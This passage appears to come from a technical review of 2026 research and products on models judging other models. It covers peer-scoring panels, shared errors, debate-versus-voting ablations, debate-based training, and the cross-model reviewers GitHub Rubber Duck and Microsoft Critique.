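Panels may be better at ranking models than at judging individual answers. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking used 55,440 scores, not counting any that models gave themselves. To check the method, they applied the same scoring to two tests with known answers. Across the 12 models, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, and 0.87 on school-level maths.

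Self-scores did worse, correlating with accuracy at only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, but two other differences favour the peer scores. First, each peer score averages 11 judges, while each self-score comes from one. Second, the judges differed in strictness. A lenient model gives itself a higher score than a strict one does, even if neither favours its own work. Peer scores are less affected because nearly the same group of judges scores every model. A fairer test would correct each self-score for how strictly that model marks the others. It would also include a single strong judge that scored all 12 models, which would apply one standard without a panel.

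A good ranking also doesn't require good individual verdicts. Random errors mostly average out over hundreds of questions, and an error that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. One of the researchers rated 540 of the answers to the models' own questions, and these ratings correlated with the peer scores at 0.52. This lower figure doesn't by itself show that the method fails on open-ended questions, because it is based on single answers, while the other figures are based on averages for whole models. The strong results on the labelled tests don't show that the method works on open-ended questions either.

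Having models write the test caused another problem, because several of them wrote the same familiar puzzles. The 420 questions contained only 346 distinct tasks, and 38% of the reasoning questions were redundant. The panel's shared habits therefore affected what the test covered as well as how the judges marked it.

### Looking for shared errors without labels

Most of these measurements require correct answers, which users often don't have. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried to find shared errors without them, using 15 open models. They study false agreement, where two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors correlate at *ρ*, the earlier formula for the overlap between two reviewers becomes:

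false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The formula shows why choosing a less correlated partner may reduce false agreement only slightly. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces false agreement to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice using verdicts from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

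Their label-free check uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true one. The check then establishes that false agreement is at least 6%, although the true figure is 10%.

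In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Its answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct ones. This makes the method weakest for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are often the ones people most want to use as judges. On three of the test sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, but the check could establish an error rate of only 2% to 11%. The method also requires pairs in which exactly one claim is true, and these are hard to construct for work such as an essay or a research proposal.

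Shared errors are a more basic problem for statistical methods that infer error rates from agreement. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, so it tends to treat a shared error as a correct answer. On a set of film reviews, the method's supposed upper estimate of false agreement was below the true rate for most pairs of models.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on both models' internal activity to identify which of the claims both had accepted were false. On data like its training data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On a new dataset this fell to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector did no better with both models' activity than with the more useful model's alone, so it was apparently finding one model's ordinary errors rather than a distinct sign of shared failure.

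Without labels or further assumptions, a user can set a lower bound on how often models agree on a false answer, but no useful upper bound, because two models that always make the same mistakes can be as consistent as two that are always right. Having people check a random sample of the claims both models accept would distinguish the two cases.

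## Ablation studies of debate between models

Judges on a panel usually vote without seeing one another's verdicts. In a debate, models read one another's answers and can revise their own before the vote, so one good argument could in principle overturn a wrong majority. Several research teams have tested this by removing or replacing parts of the debate. In most of their experiments, a plain vote or a second attempt without seeing other models' answers did about as well as the debate or better, and used less computation.

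Most of these debates were between copies of one model. Each copy reads text that the same weights produced, so this is closer to repeated self-assessment than to cross-evaluation. Measuring what cross-evaluation adds requires debates between different models.

### The steps of a debate

Suppose three agents, each a separate session of a language model, have to price the coat from the earlier example. A debate without a judge runs as follows:

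1. Each agent answers independently. Two say $80 and one says $75.
2. A program shows every agent the question, its own answer, and the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may be the same as before. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
4. The program returns the most frequent final answer.

A vote after the first step would have returned $80. The exchange helps if the agent with the right answer persuades at least one of the others, but it does harm if agents with wrong answers persuade members of a correct majority.

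If the debate does end at $75, the arguments may still not deserve the credit. A debate differs from a single answer in as many as five ways, and each needs its own control:

| Part of the debate | How it could help without the others | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | More chances to reach the right answer | The same number of independent answers |
| A second attempt | More working on the same problem | Revision without peers |
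| Peer content | Arguments expose errors | Unrelated text in place of peers' answers |
| Voting | Scattered errors cancel out | A vote before any exchange |
| Different models | Models know different things | A vote among the same models without debate |

### Voting without the debate

The simplest ablation takes a vote on the agents' answers before they read each other's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, school-level maths, medicine and common sense. They also ran three kinds of debate for two, three or five rounds each. Agents read all the other answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to combine them.

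| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate variants | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The comparison favours debate because it uses the best of nine variants, chosen after the results were known, and because the best variants made 15 model calls per question while the vote made five. Longer debates did worse. When Qwen agents read all the other answers, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Debates with a central agent scored below a single agent for both models.

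However, Qwen's 3.1-point gap comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99.0% and the best debate variant 76.0%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded. So the results better support the claim that debate adds nothing to a vote than the claim that it generally makes the answers worse.

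### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues explain the result by proving that, under certain assumptions, an agent's probability of answering correctly is a martingale during a debate. A martingale is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

Their model resembles a classic puzzle in probability, the Pólya urn. Imagine that each agent has an urn with three balls marked $75 and two marked $80. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. Three such agents answer, and each then reads all three answers, including its own. For every answer it reads, it adds one ball with that price to its urn. The urn now holds eight balls, and its contents depend on how many of the three answers were right:

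| Right answers among the three | Probability | $75 balls in the new urn | New chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 of 8 | 75.0% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives exactly 60%, the figure before the exchange. The general case works in the same way. If an urn has *a* right balls out of *m*, the chance of a right answer is *p* = *a*/*m*. An agent that reads *n* answers expects *np* of them to be right, so its expected new chance is:

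(*a* + *np*) / (*m* + *n*) = (*mp* + *np*) / (*m* + *n*) = *p*

After an exchange, agents are often more confident but on average no more accurate. A vote can still help, as the jury theorem predicts. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. This falls to 64.2% after the exchange because all three agents have learned from the same three draws, which makes their errors correlate.

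The theorem applies only if the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This is true when copies of one model read all the answers, but not when a weak model reads a stronger one's answers. In that case, the weak model should become more likely to be right and the stronger model less likely.

A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. In the urn, a careful calculation and a careless guess each add one ball. If right answers came with better arguments and so added two balls each, while wrong answers still added one, the average chance of a right answer would rise from 60% to about 66% after one exchange. The theorem's model leaves arguments out, so any evidence that they are useless has to come from experiments. Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.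 Counting would produce this result, but so would weighing arguments if bad ones misled agents as often as good ones helped them.

In another of their experiments, the program checked each agent's answer against the correct one and, once it was right, kept it for the rest of the debate. With five rounds in which agents read all the answers, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the vote's 76.9%. Debates therefore produce right answers that the final vote misses. But this doesn't show that the arguments produced them, since stopping at the right answer improves even random guessing. The self-correction experiments that Huang, Chen and colleagues criticised had the same problem.

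When there is no answer key, the majority answer is the closest substitute. In one variant, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both variants averaged about 76.3% accuracy. They recovered most of the accuracy lost in ordinary debate, but did no better than a majority vote taken before the debate.

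### Revision without peers

A vote on first answers involves neither peers nor a second attempt, so comparing it with debate cannot separate their effects. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated them in *The Cost of Consensus*. Ten copies of a model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and voted. In the debate, each copy read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning before revising. In the first control, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In the second, it read reasoning that its peers had written about unrelated problems, which kept the extra text in the prompt but removed anything specific to the question.

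The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school-level maths problems with unusually large numbers, and a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
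| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

The first two columns show that Qwen scored 33 points higher on GSM-Hard with debate, but the other columns show that agents gained as much without reading anything about the problem from another agent. Revision alone scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama were not significant. It also used fewer tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 5,396 tokens per problem when revising alone, compared with 18,240 in the debate.

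Unrelated text may have helped Qwen because it was coherent reasoning borrowed from similar problems, which agents may have used as worked examples. But it hurt Ministral, which scored 17.0 points lower on GSM-Hard with unrelated text than with revision alone. With debate, Ministral scored 27.6 points lower than with revision alone, so much of the damage may come from the presence of other text, whether or not it contains a peer's wrong answer.

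Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute part of debate's weakness to conformity. They report that 73% of Qwen agents on GSM-Hard, and 86% on the MMLU questions, gave the answer that had been most common among their peers. But these rates apparently include agents that already agreed with their peers. In a later test with a reasoning model, the rate exceeded 93% even though no more than 6.1% of agents changed their answer in any round. Debate also reduced the variety of answers to choose from, which is better evidence of conformity. After three rounds of debate, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 64.5% of the GSM-Hard problems, compared with 70.3% when the agents worked alone.

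### How much short first answers explain

Revision alone raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard by 35 points, far more than in the self-correction experiments described earlier. Voting can't account for the gain, because at least one of the ten agents had the right answer at first on only 39.7% of the problems, and no vote on the first answers could have scored higher than that. The agents must have found new right answers on later attempts.

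They may have needed those attempts because the first one was so short. On GSM-Hard, the first prompt asked for no more than four lines, and the prompt for revising in the debate did not repeat that limit. The program also limited each turn to 350 tokens, but this probably mattered little, since a single answer used 207 tokens on average, including the question, and the program failed to read at most 0.9% of answers.

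Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the output limit and told it to check its calculations. Qwen's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 43.5%, which was half the gain from ten agents revising alone and voting, and it used 630 tokens. Llama's rose from 19.7% to 40.0%, about the same as with debate. Ministral's fell from 24.7% to 18.7%, so the explanation doesn't fit every model. The test also added the room for working and the instruction to check at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

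Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which reasons at length before its first answer, gained almost nothing from revising. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, it scored 70.0% with one answer and 73.0% with a vote of ten. Revision alone raised the vote to 73.6%, and debate lowered it to 72.0%. For older models under tight limits, a second attempt helps partly because it lets them write out the reasoning that the first prompt discouraged.

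On the MMLU questions, the 350-token limit distorted the comparison between debate and revision alone. Reading peers' answers made Ministral write longer ones, and by the third round of debate 82% of its answers hit the limit before stating a result. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, debate's score rose from 40.7% to 62.0% and the score for revision alone fell from 67.0% to 65.3%, which narrowed the gap from 26 points to 3.

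### Nine independent answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, with 23 open models from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
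| School-level maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common sense was significant. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because agents had to reread one another's answers.

On a fifth task, writing short biographies, nine independent drafts outperformed debate by a wider margin. Judges rated 64.6% of the drafts' checkable claims as accurate, against 55.6% for debate. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which pooled claims from nine independent drafts but only three debate drafts.

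Ferreira and colleagues also found two technical faults that had biased their first results in opposite directions. First, long debates exceeded the amount of text some models could take in, so agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's deficit in one comparison from 1.8 points to 0.1. Second, the program capped some models' reasoning at about 4,000 tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions. The cap cut off independent answers more often than those of debaters, who could build on their peers' conclusions, and debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points. With the full allowance, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

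### Debates between different models

Ferreira and colleagues also formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, while a control collected three independent answers from each member and took a vote over all nine. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a difference of 1.0 point (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). The difference was nearly the same on a second set of problems. For teams of three strong models, however, debate was ahead by 0.4 points. Debate and voting did equally well overall for teams of four models with one duplicated to make five agents.

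Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from their first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This is the most direct sign in these studies that reading a different model's work can help. Across the experiments, 7.6% of cases changed from wrong to right and 4.0% changed from right to wrong.

These corrections do not necessarily make debate better than a vote. A wrong majority is easier to overturn in a mixed team, whose strongest member may still have the right answer, than among three copies of one model, for which the question is probably too hard. Adding voters can also correct wrong majorities. In the earlier jury example, going from three judges to nine removed more than half of them without any discussion.

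Ten of the mixed teams debated for one to five rounds. A vote on the first answers was right 84.6% of the time, and a single exchange raised this to 87.2%. Accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% in further rounds. The first exchange also doubled the number of answers, so the gain isn't purely a result of reading peers' answers.

On general knowledge and common sense, some teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by ten points or more. In those cases, voting gained 16.4 points and debate 13.5, so the benefit came from combining the models, not from their discussion. But the baseline was a single answer from the best member, and repeated answers from that member might have done as well. Mistral-7B went from 49% to 73% on common sense with nine answers of its own. To show that mixing models helps, a study would have to compare nine answers from several models with nine from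 the best of them.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams gave inconsistent results. On GSM-Hard, a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% by debating and 50.0% by revising alone. Debates among only Llama agents had scored 39.3%, and debates among only Ministral agents 20.7%, so mixing models appeared to help a lot. But on the MMLU questions, the same team scored 48.0% by debating and 54.5% by revising alone. A team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard by debating, far below the 58.8% Qwen scored without Llama. Each result comes from a single run of 100 problems.

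Assigning different roles to copies of one model is a way to seek variety without using several models, but it has usually lowered accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues told agents to act as characters such as a Roman jurist or a chess grandmaster. Teams with three very similar characters scored 4 to 7 points lower on maths, general knowledge and common sense than teams without characters. Teams with the most varied characters generally lost less. Roles suited to the task may do better. When Choi and colleagues used roles such as doctor and psychologist on medical questions, debate reached 84.2% and a vote reached 82.4%.

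### Results in favour of debate

In *MADIAVE* (2025), Huang and Caragea report a clearer advantage for debate. GPT-4o inferred details of 1,610 products, such as neckline style, from a picture and a title. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, a vote over ten independent answers scored 86.7%, and a single answer scored 85.7%. Debate and voting each used ten calls.

However, the 87.9% appears to combine results from different rounds. Its score in each of the five product categories matches the best from any round, which came after two rounds in some categories and after three or five in others. The overall score after all five rounds was 86.8%, or about two more products correct than the vote. After two rounds it was 87.4%, or about 12 more than the vote, with only four calls. That would be a useful reduction in calls, but two rounds was the best of the four lengths tried, and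 Huang and Caragea report no significance test for the difference.

In experiments that paired a strong model with a weak one, the weak model improved and the strong one often changed right answers to wrong ones. The urn model predicts this pattern. A user who wants the strong model's best answer may therefore get a worse answer by letting it read a weaker model's objections.

Other work suggests that debate suits some questions better than others. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) limited each method to 960 output tokens per question. In the debate, two agents criticised each other and a moderator gave the verdict, with the same model playing all three roles.

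| Model and task | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions that combine several facts | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, questions that combine several facts | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school-level maths | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, school-level maths | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

No method was best in every row. Debate won only in the first, where it also used much more of its token budget than the vote did. Its poor maths result for Llama may reflect how the budget was split, since each debater had only 192 tokens for a first answer. Giving methods equal budgets can favour whichever one needs the fewest tokens per step.

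For Llama on the 300 fact-combining questions, debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and spoiled 37 of its right ones. It corrected 16 and spoiled 2 when all three votes had differed, but corrected 17 and spoiled 18 when they had been unanimous. A program could therefore take a vote first and hold a debate only when all three answers differ. This rule scored 45.0% for Llama, 1.3 points more than always debating, and 50.7% for Ministral, 1.7 points more than always voting, but neither gain was significant.

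The rule would also miss the 17 unanimous errors that debate corrected, which are 36% of its successes. Hu and colleagues give 66% in their text, but their table doesn't support it. With either number, disagreement among samples suggests that debate is unlikely to do harm, but it is a poor guide to where debate is needed.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's reasoning model also did better with debate on one test, a set of 100 MMLU questions. It scored 90% with debate, 87% by revising alone and 86% with a vote on first answers, so debate led revision by three questions.

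In all these experiments, every agent had the same information. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier work found debate's clearest benefits where the debaters knew something the judge did not, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The case against using debate in place of voting doesn't apply there, because debaters can give the judge new evidence that it can't get by counting its own answers.

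### Training on the outcome of a debate

A debate that takes too much computation for everyday use might still produce good training data. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model answer a question and revise once after reading one another's responses. A program divided the final responses into those that agreed with the majority and those that did not. Training then made the majority's reasoning more likely and the minority's less likely, without using the correct answers. The researchers call the method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA.

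The ablation tested whether the debate mattered by applying the same kind of training to majority answers from a single round of independent responses. The table shows how many points each version added to the accuracy of one model answering alone.

| Model | Competition maths, vote | Competition maths, debate | School-level maths, vote | School-level maths, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 2.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 23.8 |
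| Llama, 3 billion | 3.4 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Phi, 4 billion | 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.7 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 18.2 |

Debate gave the larger gain in all eight comparisons. A different training method, which rewarded agreement with the single-round majority, beat debate for Qwen on both tests but did worse in the other six cases and sometimes lowered accuracy.

This is better evidence for debate than most of the results at answering time, but the debate version differed in both its labels, which came from the revised answers, and its training prompts, which included the peers' reasoning. In a separate comparison on school-level maths, where both versions used debate labels, including that reasoning added 0.9 to 1.9 points to the first answers of the three larger models. The reasoning therefore probably explains some of the advantage, and the better labels may explain the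 rest.

The models were also limited to 256 tokens per response, and they partly learned to finish within that limit. For Qwen on school-level maths, the share of debate responses without a readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted when they removed the limit.

MACA's debaters were all copies of the model being trained, so the model learns to repeat mistakes that most copies share. Debaters from different model families might share fewer mistakes, although the error correlations between families suggest that many would remain. Samanta and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work. A fair test would compare training on a mixed team's debates with training on a vote among the same models, since a stronger team member could improve the labels with or without a debate.

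## What companies report about cross-model review in products

In 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft each released a product in which a model from one developer reviews the work of a model from another. Both reported gains over the same system without the review, but neither tested whether the reviewer had to be a different model.

### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026, GitHub gave the name Rubber Duck to a review agent in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. Programmers sometimes explain their code aloud to a rubber duck, because putting a problem into words can reveal the mistake. When the user chose a Claude model as the main agent, GPT-5.4 reviewed its work. The main agent can ask for a review after drafting a plan, after making a complex change, after writing tests but before running them, or when it gets stuck. The user can request a review at any time. GitHub expected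 reviews to help most at the planning stage, since later work builds on the plan's mistakes.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the code but can't edit it. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and ignores style. The main agent then decides what to change.

GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large programming problems from real open-source projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. It scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

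GitHub did not publish the scores, the number of problems or any confidence intervals, and it's unclear whether the 3.8% is relative or in percentage points. The gap between Sonnet and Opus was probably small, though. GitHub reports that reviews helped more on difficult problems, so the overall gain was presumably below 3.8 points. If that gain was 74.7% of the gap, the two models were at most about five points apart.

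One of the three bugs that GitHub describes was in the search code of Open Library, an online book catalogue. A loop overwrote the same dictionary key on every pass, so every search lost three of the four categories for filtering results, with no error message. The example shows that the reviewer can find a serious bug, but not that Claude would have missed it if asked to review the code in a new session.

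GitHub later added Claude as the reviewer for sessions run by a GPT model, and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. In June, GitHub (2026) made Rubber Duck generally available. The April results don't cover either new pairing, and the experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that it matters which model reviews. Claude's reviews helped GPT-5.5 in that experiment, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's results worse. Those reviewers rewrote the programs, though, while Rubber Duck only advises, so Claude can ignore a bad objection.

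### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Microsoft's features are part of Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and an organisation's files, then writes reports with citations. A Microsoft employee who posts as gauravanand (2026) announced them on 30 March in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*.

In the first, Critique, one model plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft, and a second model reviews it. Microsoft names GPT as the writer and Claude as the reviewer. Claude checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a citation. It then writes an improved version as the final text, so the reviewer's writing ability affects the result more than in Rubber Duck.

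The second feature, Council, has GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time and each write a full report. According to Microsoft, the user gets both reports and a summary, written by a separate judge model, of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. As with a panel's votes, agreement between the reports can reflect a shared error, for instance if both models relied on the same faulty web page.

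Both features were previews for customers in Microsoft's early-access programme. The launch post described Critique as the default, but Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators updated on 29 April, says Critique runs only when the user selects it.

### What the DRACO scores compare

Microsoft reported an evaluation of Critique but not of Council. The evaluation used *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on requests from users of Perplexity, an AI search company. The tasks have about 39 criteria on average, such as a fact that the report must state correctly. A judge model decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted total with deductions for faults such as unsupported claims.

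Press accounts of Critique quote a margin of 13.88 over a Perplexity system that uses Claude Opus 4.6. They also quote scores of 57.4 and 42.7, which are 14.7 points apart. The numbers come from two different comparisons:

| System | Score | Critique's lead in points | Lead as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | 57.4 | | |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 7.0 | 13.88% |
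| Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 14.1 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 14.7 | 34.4% |

The 13.88 is a relative increase over Perplexity's 50.4. The 42.7 belongs to Claude Opus 4.6 working outside Perplexity's system.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded all of these reports. Microsoft ran only Critique and took the other scores from the DRACO paper, so the systems did their research at different times. The 7.0-point lead had a standard error of 1.90, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 3.3 to 10.7 points. Another judge might have given a different lead. Perplexity's system with Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 alone by 7.7 points when GPT-5.2 graded, 10.7 when Gemini 3 Pro did, and 5.4 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

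Critique's lead over Perplexity is weak evidence that a second model helps, because the two products also differ in their search tools, instructions and much else. Changing the model in Perplexity's system from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised its score by 7.1 points, about as much as Critique's whole lead. DRACO treats each product as a black box and leaves the question of how much each component contributes to future work.

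Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with and without Critique is more useful. With Critique, scores rose by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The improvements were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. If the overall score also rose by about three points, Researcher would have scored about 54 without Critique, which is still higher than Perplexity. The review would then account for less than half of the 7.0-point lead.

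This comparison removes the second model, the review instructions and the extra computation together, so it can't separate their effects. The judge, GPT-5.2, adds some doubt because it comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the drafts. A preference for related models could have helped Researcher against the Claude-based systems. That preference is less likely to explain Critique's gain over ordinary Researcher, since Claude's rewriting should make a GPT draft less like GPT's own text.

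### The missing comparisons

Three further tests would help to explain the gains. Neither company reported any of them.

| Comparison | Rubber Duck | Critique | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | Sonnet reviews Sonnet's work | GPT reviews GPT's draft | GPT writes both reports |
| The other model alone | GPT-5.4 solves the problems | Claude writes the report | Claude writes the only report |
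| Extra computation without review | Sonnet reasons for longer or tries again | GPT does more research | One model does twice the research |

The first comparison would test whether a second review is enough, regardless of which model does it. GitHub argues in its launch post that a model reviewing its own work keeps the same blind spots, but gives no results for Sonnet as the reviewer. In Song's ten-condition experiment, GPT-5.4's reviews of Claude's work did not score significantly higher than Claude's own reviews in a new session.

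Running the reviewing model alone would show whether it is better at the task. If GPT-5.4 alone solved more of GitHub's problems than Sonnet did with GPT-5.4's help, users would do better to switch models. Xiang and colleagues made this comparison in their experiment and found that Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44).

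The last comparison would rule out extra work as the explanation. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that extra work can improve a review. They had three Claude models review 90 proposed changes to Django, a web framework, at three effort settings. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and it rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes at each of those settings.

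The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 51% of the wrong changes at high effort. Someone who compared this result with Opus at low effort could conclude that Haiku was better at catching errors, at about a sixth of the cost. But the exact effect of effort is uncertain, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort no longer met the researchers' standard for significance for any of the three models.

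### Evidence from real code reviews

No independent field study from 2026 appears to have compared same-model and different-model reviewers by the errors they catch. The closest is *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026), which identified 248,641 pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, that AI products had both written and reviewed. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some receiving both kinds of review.

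Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58–65% more comments per pull request when reviewing their own product's work than when reviewing other products' work. OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. The gap came mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the two sets of pull requests also differed in the size and type of changes. The data don't show which comments were right, so more comments may not mean a better review.

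Different products may run the same model. A single product may also run several models, as when GPT reviews Claude inside Copilot. Defining cross-review by product would count that as a product reviewing itself, even though the models are different.

*Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) reports a test by Greptile, which sells automated code review. The test compared how well models review their own code and each other's, using 500 pull requests written with Claude Code and 500 written with Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed all of them three times. Claude found 60.0% of the serious bugs in the other model's code and 53.7% in its own, while GPT-5.5 found 62.0% in the other model's code and 50.5% in its own.

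The average difference is 8.9 points. Both models reviewed both sets of bugs, so neither a stronger reviewer nor an easier set can explain the difference. This makes the test better evidence for cross-evaluation than GitHub's or Microsoft's results, although Greptile has an interest in the outcome. It now offers a feature that sends each change to a model that did not write it.

The difference could arise even if models have no blind spot for their own reasoning. A developer using Claude may have had Claude check the code before submitting it, which would remove many of the bugs Claude can find. The list of known bugs could also favour the other model. Caridad built the list from evidence such as reactions to review comments and the later history of the code. If GPT-based tools had written most of the comments on Claude's code, the list would contain more of the bugs that GPT tends to find.

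The prompt also affected how many bugs the reviewer reported. GPT-5.5 at first posted one or two comments per review and reported few of the known bugs, even though others often appeared in its reasoning. Asking for seven to ten comments raised its recall. Caridad reports no precision figures, so it is unknown how many false alarms the extra comments added.

Two smaller sources show why comparisons between models need a repeat review by the same model as a control. *LLM Code Reviews* covers real reviews by eight model versions from five providers. No single model found more than about 64% of the confirmed issues in code, but another run of the same model might have found some of the rest. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon gave Codex and Claude Opus the same code and prompt, and each found problems that the other missed. Kwon declined to attribute this to model family. Only one reviewer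 could run code, one used 251,000 tokens and the other 129,000, and neither model reviewed the code twice.

### The practical case

Customers may care more about how much a product improves than about what caused the improvement. A developer who already uses Sonnet in Copilot wants to know whether turning on Rubber Duck will solve more problems. GitHub's comparison with Sonnet alone addresses that question, even if a different reviewer would have done as well. The comparison of Researcher with and without Critique does the same for Researcher customers. GitHub acknowledges that each review adds delay and computation, but argues that catching mistakes early can save time and computation overall, though it gives no figures for the saving.

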